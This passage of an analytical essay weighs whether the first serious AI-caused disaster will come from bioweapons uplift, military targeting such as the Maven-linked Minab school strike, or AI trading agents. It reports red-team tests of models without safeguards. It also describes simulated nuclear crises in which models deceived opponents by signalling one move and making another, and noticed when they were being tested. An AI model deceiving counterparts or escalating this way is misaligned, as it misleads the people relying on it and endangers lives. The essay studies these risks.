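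In response to a separate question about safeguards, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. With two sets of measures, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the added risk. AI companies would have to keep their best models off the open internet and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Governments of the major economies would have to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

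Neither set of measures is fully in force. Developers still release strong models that anyone can download, and in early 2026 no American rule required DNA companies to screen orders, according to Transformer. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that proper screening would have caught. The 0.4% is therefore an estimate of what policy could achieve, while the 1.25% is closer to what the same experts would expect under present rules if AI became that helpful.

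The 1.5% figure has a different problem. It was conditional on AI matching the top team, which happened before the study came out. Most respondents had expected this after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found that o3 had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now five times their baseline.

But when FRI asked again, after o3 had matched the virologists, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The two surveys had different groups of respondents, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to expect a new capability to alarm them more than it does once it exists.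 The respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The 0.3% also includes accidental releases, such as leaks from laboratories that never used AI. But 100,000 deaths is 2,000 times the threshold used here. Attacks just above that threshold are presumably much more likely, but neither survey asked about them.

### Novices in a real laboratory

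The best evidence on whether AI gives people practical skill comes from a randomized trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, but only half could use language models. That half had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

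The participants received training only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use a language model. Using harmless materials, they had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

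Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. Model users had their largest advantage in growing human cells, where 69% of them succeeded compared with 55% of the others, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further on average, and did better than the others at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

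So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

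Amodei had written that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial's results are compatible with a doubling but make a tripling look unlikely, at least for beginners in a laboratory. If AI multiplies the chance of success by only 1.4, an attack by a beginner who used it would probably fail the but-for test.

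The result surprised the forecasters Parry and colleagues had asked to predict it. Their median guess was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with language models. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the outcome, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of a large outbreak, nine raised it, and the rest did not change it.

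| Scenario | Median yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | Williams and colleagues, experts |
| AI matches the best virologists on the VCT | 1.5% | Williams and colleagues, experts |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | Williams and colleagues, experts |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | Williams and colleagues, experts |
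| Before the trial's result | 0.3% | Parry and colleagues, all respondents |
| After the trial's result | 0.2% | Parry and colleagues, all respondents |
| A future trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% | Parry and colleagues, all respondents |

In the last scenario, AI makes beginners five times as successful, but the forecast risk only a little more than doubles. The forecasters evidently think laboratory skill is one of several barriers, and that an attacker who overcame it would often fail at another.

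### Bad hands or bad advice

The trial did not establish why the models helped so little. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If that is the barrier, better chatbots won't help much, because text can't teach a beginner what healthy cells look like. The participants' fondness for YouTube fits this explanation.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records and found another explanation. They looked at DNA assembly, a task that starts with planning done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 of 60 participants with asking for the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the problem. But many of the 56 had also asked for several wrong materials. In their last attempt,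 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method.

That leaves 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate the original coding implied. The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. It also covers only one of the three central tasks. But it still weakens the most comforting reading of the trial, because newer models are likely to fix errors in planning. The forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to show 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but they made those predictions before the reanalysis and might well go higher now.

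Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, includes a trial in which people worked on the written plan for a virology experiment. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the report, the average score was 0.27 without the model and 0.68 with its most capable setup. This effect is much larger than the one Active Site found, though a written plan is also where a language model should help most. People using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with an earlier Claude model, and a plan with that many would probably fail.

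### How the newest models do

AI companies publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for the few leading specialists needed to develop new weapons.

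In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. The company called the second judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusions in its September card for Mythos 5.1. There, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes even the lower threshold, so it assumes that the model does and applies the matching protections. It describes the remaining catastrophic risk as "low, but still not negligible". OpenAI similarly put all of its GPT-5.6 models in its "High" category for biological and chemical capability.

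The VCT is no longer very informative. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts, and Anthropic's three most recent models at the time scored within 0.04 of one another. More useful evidence comes from exercises in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model without safeguards. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved them a meaningful amount of time and filled gaps outside their own specialty. No expert Anthropic has consulted has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

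A group of Anthropic's fellows with scientific training also tried to plan a new or enhanced agent, and graders rated their plans as only marginally feasible. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures, and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew enough to challenge it caught these errors, and the others carried them forward. Hong and colleagues suggest that their laboratory results were weak for the same reason, since beginners may not recognise a bad answer that an expert could reject.

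For now, AI seems to help skilled people more than the unskilled loner in Amodei's argument. Transformer found that most biosecurity experts also worried more about someone like a disgruntled virologist than about an untrained person. But skilled attackers, like the most capable hackers, need AI's help least.

The November cards show modest progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours to solve a difficult research problem with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without a model, compared with 8.4 days for the work teams did with an earlier model. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, agrees that the model is below the higher threshold, but doubts that the method would give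 warning before a later model crossed it.

OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether simple, open-ended questions to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would produce ideas for new biological threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the experts found the model weak at this and poor at combining known concepts into anything new.

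Models' weakness at inventing new threats is reassuring about the worst pandemics, but much less so about an attack that kills 50 people, which needn't involve anything new. The lower threshold is the relevant one for an attack of that size, and the leading companies already act as if their models had crossed it. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, this is also why Anthropic's assessment now concentrates on whether models can replace or speed up experts. That focus makes sense for the company, but it means new evidence about beginners arrives slowly.

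Automation could eventually make the argument about skilled hands irrelevant. Turner also describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human help, from designing the experiment to recovering from mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. Some commercial laboratories already let customers run experiments by instructing robots, but Transformer reported that in early 2026 many procedures were still too complex to automate fully.

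### Aum Shinrikyo and the shortage of attackers

Sceptics can point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to kill large numbers of people. *Bioweapons*, an online research report, says the cult had a budget of about $1 billion and scientists with doctorates, and counts it among the non-state groups that have consistently failed at biological attacks. In 1995 the cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical nerve agent. Amodei thinks it didn't use a contagious disease because it couldn't make or obtain one.

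Fourteen deaths are too few for a serious disaster as defined here, but Transformer also reports 50 severe injuries, so the attack would have met California's casualty threshold.

The Aum case can support either side. A sceptic could argue that money, doctorates and years of effort were not enough, so a chatbot is unlikely to be. But David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult failed to work out where and how to release what it had made. A better-planned release could have killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. Current AI agents are good at planning. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that this operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory work, which most tests of AI measure. Aum's history also suggests that the first disaster of this kind could be chemical. Anthropic's thresholds cover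 both chemical and biological weapons, but the forecasts above concern only disease.

Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few, she says, it is very hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what holds people back. Cyberattacks, by contrast, hit companies every day, so researchers can study which ones fail and why. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described studies of the subject as immature and often speculative. The Active Site trial has since answered part of that criticism, but it measured people's abilities, not their intentions.

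Manheim thinks terrorism is rare because most people don't want to do it. Amodei considers this the best objection to his argument. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and takes months of patience that most disturbed individuals don't have. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers prepared long and carefully, and that the wrong combination only has to occur once. This is a good reason to spend money on prevention, but a weaker reason to expect a biological disaster before other kinds, since an event that only has to happen once may take decades.

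Materials and hands-on skill are the other two barriers. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people overrate the skill barrier. It divides laboratory know-how into routine skills, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, and expert judgment, which takes years and is a real obstacle. It argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only the routine skills, which high-school students learn for competitions.

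The trial partly supports them. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, a skill usually thought to require a mentor. But only about one in 15 completed all three central tasks, even with easier conditions than an attacker would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and every material, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to join the stages together. An attacker would have to find the space, equipment and supplies without attracting attention.

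If Jia and colleagues are right that the skills are common, the argument for AI as the cause is weaker in one respect. They cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone. If many people already have the skills and almost none of them attack anyone, then skill was never the main limit, and adding more skilled people through AI would raise the risk only in proportion to their number. Amodei's argument depends on the skills being scarce enough that most would-be attackers lack them, and easy enough for a model to pass on. The evidence from 2025 supports the first condition better than the second. The evidence from 2026 increasingly supports the second, mostly because of improvements in planning and advice.

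So far, the misuse that AI companies have caught looks different from his example. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked several attempts to use Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one request for help with a grant application for a project to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) counts five such cases, all involving scientists. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). People planning an attack don't usually apply for grants, so some of these scientists may have been doing ordinary, if risky, research. If a virus from a project like that escaped and killed people, the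 disaster would be an accident.

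## The case that military use causes the first disaster

An army at war already has trained staff, weapons and orders to use them, so one mistake can kill hundreds of people. A terrorist who wants to start an epidemic needs rare skills and an unusual motive. AI could help send a missile to the wrong building, which may already have happened on February 28, 2026. It could also speed up a crisis until two countries are fighting a war that neither chose.

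### The school in Minab

That morning the United States and Israel began a war on Iran. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, heard the news and started sending pupils home. Many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children. Shortly after 11:15 a missile hit the building, and a second followed within minutes. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

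EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission arrived at the same figures and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The figures of 175 or more in many articles date from the first weeks. In April, an Iranian prosecutor reduced his country's count from 168 to 156. By any of these counts, the strike killed at least three times as many people as the threshold for a serious disaster.

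There is little doubt that American forces carried out the attack, although the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described a preliminary military finding in March that they did. Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

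American records still listed the school as part of that compound, although comparing old and new satellite images would have shown the change. The Washington Post (2026) found that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. The Decoder reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the target database. The databases also carried warnings that information about possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed those warnings because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

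An outside general appointed by the Pentagon to investigate submitted a first report in April. In May the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). But Central Command was still holding the report in July. By then nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a strike like this, though one official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace it. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on November 3. The findings were still unpublished on November 26, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

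### What the Maven system did

American planners chose targets with the Maven Smart System, a program made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen, where officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can also suggest targets, rank them and propose weapons. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

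In September, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of Maven's part, citing people involved in the internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, Maven took in the outdated record and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, a lapse Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

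Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In a television interview, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, denied that AI picks targets and described targeting as a process. But figures he gave in the same interview, reported by Stan (2026) in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, help explain why critics worry. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If the 50 planners worked 40-hour weeks, the planning time per strike fell from four working hours to about 14 seconds. These figures cover only planning, and the officers who approve a strike may look at it for longer, but they too would have had to get through 1,000 targets.

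Anthropic knows less than Palantir does. Its CEO, Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Early coverage focused on Claude anyway. *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026) argues that this was a distraction, because the targeting ran on Maven, which hardly anyone was discussing. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use.

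The strongest defence of the software is that people had already made the mistake. Former officials told Albergotti that the compound would have come from a target list that human analysts built over decades. They thought AI would probably have avoided the error, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images would have revealed the school. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March also attributed the strike to a common kind of human error in wartime.

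This account is compatible with Bloomberg's. Analysts left a wrong entry on a list, and Maven included it in recommendations that staff trusted too much. Albergotti was also writing in March, six months before Bloomberg's sources described the review's findings.

### Was this the first serious AI disaster?

At least five things went wrong before the missiles were launched, and AI had a clear part in only one or two of them.

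| Failure | Source | Would it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The target record was about ten years out of date | EconoTimes, The Washington Post | Yes |
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | The Decoder | Yes |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old information | Cohen | Perhaps, but the pace of planning may have encouraged it |
| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | EconoTimes | Probably, since Bloomberg linked it to staff cuts |
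| Staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | EconoTimes | No |

AI probably made the strike more likely, which is the least demanding test of causation. A staff that prepares 1,000 targets in hours will check each one less carefully than a staff with two weeks, and striking the school was the kind of mistake a careful check would have caught.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether the strike would have happened at roughly the same time without AI. The United States chose the day the war began, so planners could have prepared a target list by hand beforehand, and a Revolutionary Guard base would have been an obvious entry. Human analysts had also failed to correct the record for ten years. But a slower process would have covered fewer targets and left more time for questions.

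The strike fails the strictest test, which requires an AI system to have chosen the harmful act itself. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, and David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person made the decision, though neither account shows that the person exercised much judgment.

On this evidence, AI contributed to the deaths in Minab, but it is too early to call it a substantial cause. The Pentagon's report could change that judgment in either direction. If it shows that an officer accepted Maven's recommendation with no other reason to think the target was valid, Minab would meet the definition of a serious AI disaster, and it happened eight months before the Binance theft. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the deaths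 to Maven's recommendations. But software wrote that summary from press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence.

Even then, Minab might not be the first serious AI-caused disaster. Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (+972 Magazine, 2024) reported that Israeli officers in Gaza used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants, and that some spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that the system produced a list of targets. Several strikes in that war killed more than 50 people, and the public doesn't know which of them, if any, targeted someone the system had marked.

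Armies may not know what AI caused either, since they cannot tell afterwards if they keep no record of when they used it. An American official boasted in 2024 that AI had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *We want to use it for everything*.

The clearest known case is much smaller. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the current system, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, it killed two farm workers on their way home and maimed a third. The American military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the strike probably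 would not have happened without AI. It is not yet known whether the same is true of Minab.

### Why people approve what software proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when there are good reasons to doubt it. Diligent, capable people show it too. Suppose an officer reviews targets proposed by a system that is right 99 times in 100. She checks the first 50 thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, so thorough checking starts to look like a waste of time. The screen shows a target based on last week's images in the same format as one based on a ten-year-old file, so she can't easily see which deserves more attention. She has to explain each rejection but can approve a target with one click, and the system keeps adding targets to the queue.

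Adding more reviewers helps much less if they all rely on the same information. If two people work independently and each catches nine errors in ten, together they miss only one in 100. But if both rely on the same database, both will miss whatever is wrong with it. That seems to have happened in Minab, where Albergotti's sources thought reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

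The number of strikes matters as much as the rate of error. American forces had hit 13,000 targets in Iran after a month. If one in 1,000 of those strikes was a serious mistake, there were 13 such mistakes, and a single strike on a crowded building could kill 50 people. AI could therefore make each strike more accurate and still make a disaster more likely by enabling many more strikes.

Maven was also less accurate than human analysts in Pentagon data first published in 2024, identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the analysts (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also concern recognising things in images, such as the vehicle in Syria, so they are weak evidence about cases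 involving a fixed building on an old list.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that officers now have so little time to review a target that mistakes are bound to follow. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than how the work is divided between humans and machines. In his experience, civilians often die because of false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies the existing process will repeat such errors faster. The eight-month delay over Minab suggests that this checking isn't happening quickly.

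### How a crisis could outrun its leaders

The second kind of military disaster can happen without a mistaken target. For example, two rival countries might have warships in the same strait when one country's software detects that the other has moved several missile launchers and rates an attack as likely. The officers want a day to find out more, but they know that the rival can now plan hundreds of strikes in a few hours. If they wait and the attack comes, they may lose their launchers. So they move the launchers out of their bases and put their aircraft on alert.

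The rival's software has learned to treat those steps as preparation for an attack, so it raises its own estimate of the chance of one. Each side has correctly observed what the other is doing but misunderstood why. An hour later a nervous crew fires at a drone, and both governments are dealing with reports of combat before their leaders have spoken to each other.

This scenario is an example of structural failure because no single system malfunctions. It depends on three conditions. Staff have to trust the warnings, as automation bias would lead them to. The time for decisions has to shrink, which happens as soon as either side believes the other can act faster. Each side's software has to classify the other side's precautions as threats. Human intelligence services have long misread each other in the same way, but a slow exchange gives diplomats a chance to intervene. Military hacking agents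 that spread further than their operators intended could start the same cycle.

A war that began this way would almost certainly kill more than 50 people. But it would be very hard to attribute to AI, since historians still argue about the causes of even those wars whose participants left detailed records.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

No war is known to have started this way, so researchers have turned to simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, the models could choose among 27 actions, from opening negotiations to launching nuclear weapons. Some simulations started with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others started peacefully.

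All five models in the study escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to get into arms races. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, which armies are unlikely to use. All the models are now long out of date.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London repeated the exercise with much stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, and the models often deceived each other by signaling one thing and doing another.

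At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or gave in to the other side's demands, though models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats more often provoked the opponent than made it back down. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit, but escalated sharply when told that a game would end on a fixed turn.

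The 95% figure is not an estimate of what would happen if real governments used these models. The game made nuclear use more likely by starting with a crisis between two nuclear powers and offering many nuclear options. To imitate the accidents of war, it also made some actions harsher than the model had chosen, which happened in 86% of the games. The sample was small, with 21 games among three models, so one model's tendencies can affect many of the results.

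A more basic problem is that a language model asked to play a president may write what a president would do in a thriller. Nobody dies in the game, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Real leaders have advisers, allies and generals who can refuse or delay. People also behave more aggressively in games than in office, so models should be compared with people playing the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed considerably with the details of the scenario. This result is much less alarming than Payne's, though the models were older.

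The games are better evidence of how models would advise officers than of how they would command forces. An officer might ask a model for five possible responses to a blockade. If the model is biased towards escalation, the list will be too, and an officer with ten minutes to decide will probably choose from it. Payne's models also differed from one another, and Sankar says that people who build applications on Maven choose their own models and can switch. The Pentagon could therefore unintentionally change the tone of its military advice by changing its supplier.

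### Human approval, nuclear command and older mistakes

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person has the time, the information and the authority to say no. Defenders of military AI point out that people still approve strikes. As far as anyone has shown, people approved the strike in Minab too, and the school was still hit. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review".

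Nuclear weapons have stronger protection. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use them, and governments have strong reasons to keep a chatbot away from the launch order. There is therefore good reason to doubt that anything like Payne's games will happen soon. Human control of the launch decision would help less in the invented crisis in the strait, where AI influences the warnings a leader receives and the conventional moves that come before a nuclear decision. A disaster could also be serious while falling far short of nuclear war.

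The best objection is that militaries have always killed civilians by mistake. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, nearly twice as many as died in Minab. Investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew, and no AI was involved. Baker uses the same case to argue that the problem began long before language models, with systems that turn a doubtful judgment into a neat display on a screen. If such disasters already happen every few decades, one more in 2026 does not show that AI has raised the rate.

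AI might even lower the risk to civilians. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare military databases with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. Such a check would very likely have found the school. But Lewis says militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. They have mostly asked for speed. Shabibi's analysis of strikes in Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017, found no evidence that the software reduced harm to civilians. That doesn't prove it increased the harm, because the war was changing at the same time.

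These objections weaken the claim that AI is what makes war dangerous more than they weaken the prediction that the first AI-caused disaster will be military. Current wars involve thousands of strikes a month, many of them using software, so opportunities for a lethal error are far more frequent than attempts to make a biological weapon. But it is hard to prove that AI was a substantial cause, especially when the army that made the mistake holds the evidence.

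International rules are unlikely to arrive in time to change this. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without a person, so they probably would not cover a system like Maven, which recommends targets for an officer to approve.

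## The case that financial markets fail first

Computers place most of the orders on stock exchanges, and no one approves each order the way an officer approves a military target. The computers react to one another within milliseconds and keep trading until a rule or a person stops them. Loans and shared investments also link banks and funds, so a forced sale by one firm can cause losses at others. Thomas (2026), in *Where will AI strike first?*, calls a market meltdown the "frontrunner" for many people who expect an AI disaster, though he expects AI to wreck the film and video-game industries first.

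Thomas imagines an ambiguous headline that makes trading systems all sell at once because they learned from the same data and so react alike. He also writes that AI systems already move most of the money on major exchanges, which is true only if "AI" includes ordinary trading programs that follow fixed rules. Researchers have started to test whether newer systems that read the news and make their own decisions would sell together.

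### How one sale leads to the next

A falling price can force investors to sell shares they think are cheap. Many funds buy shares with borrowed money, and their lenders ask for cash when the price drops. Other funds have rules that make them sell after a loss of a certain size. Each sale lowers the price further and can push another fund past its limit.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $100, and five funds own a million shares each. Few people are buying, so a fund that quickly sells its whole stake lowers the price by $3. A false report of fraud appears, some small investors sell, and the price falls to $97.

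| Fund | Sells when the price is at or below | Price after it has sold |
|---|---|---|
| A | $97 | $94 |
| B | $95 | $91 |
| C | $92 | $88 |
| D | $89 | $85 |
| E | $86 | $82 |

The report lowered the share price by $3, and the funds' selling lowered it by another $15. The company's market value has fallen by $1.8 billion, though nothing has happened to its business. If Fund B had waited until $90 to sell, the cascade would have stopped at $94.

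Differences between investors therefore protect a market, and AI may reduce them. If all five funds used the same model to read the news, they might all sell in response to the report itself. The price would still fall to $82, but too quickly for bargain hunters to buy first. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models a similar loop among AI advisers for ordinary savers. Millions of advisers run on a few underlying models and check risk with the same data, and their combined sales lower the prices used in the next check.

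### Two failures before modern AI

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour, in what is now known as the Flash Crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that nearly $1 trillion in value briefly disappeared. A large automated sale had begun while investors were nervous, and many firms whose programs normally buy and sell all day cut back or withdrew. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in its main stock futures contract for five seconds. Prices soon began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

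On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes without any herding by other firms. Its staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent out millions of unwanted orders until staff shut the system down. Investors had to rescue the firm within days.

Neither event involved AI in the modern sense. Knight's loss was permanent but less than half the $1 billion threshold, while the much larger loss in 2010 was mostly temporary.

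Markets now have more protection. American exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares if the price stays too far from its recent average, and brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits. EU rules also require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

### A simulated crash with AI agents

Wang and Saxena tested whether these protections would work against agents built on language models. They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model managed 300 shares and saw each of 108 market situations three times. In half of the situations, an unsourced headline reported that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

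Some real hoaxes also misled the models. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American shares briefly lost $136 billion. Given the original tweet, Gemini sold in 28% of cases and often identified it as a known hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini seems to have memorized this hoax without getting better at detecting similar ones.

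The researchers then put hundreds of agents with these habits into a simulated market for one company's shares. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, about as long as a popular trading agent takes to make one. Other traders bought when the price fell below the shares' true value. Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more, it did so in every run.

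The timing of the sales mattered more than their size. When a single seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%. It fell by 9.6% when 400 agents, who held the same number of shares between them, tried to sell within four minutes of the headline.

| Protection, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Average fall after the fake headline | Average fall in a crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
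| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no protection | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange trading pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents must confirm the news with a second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
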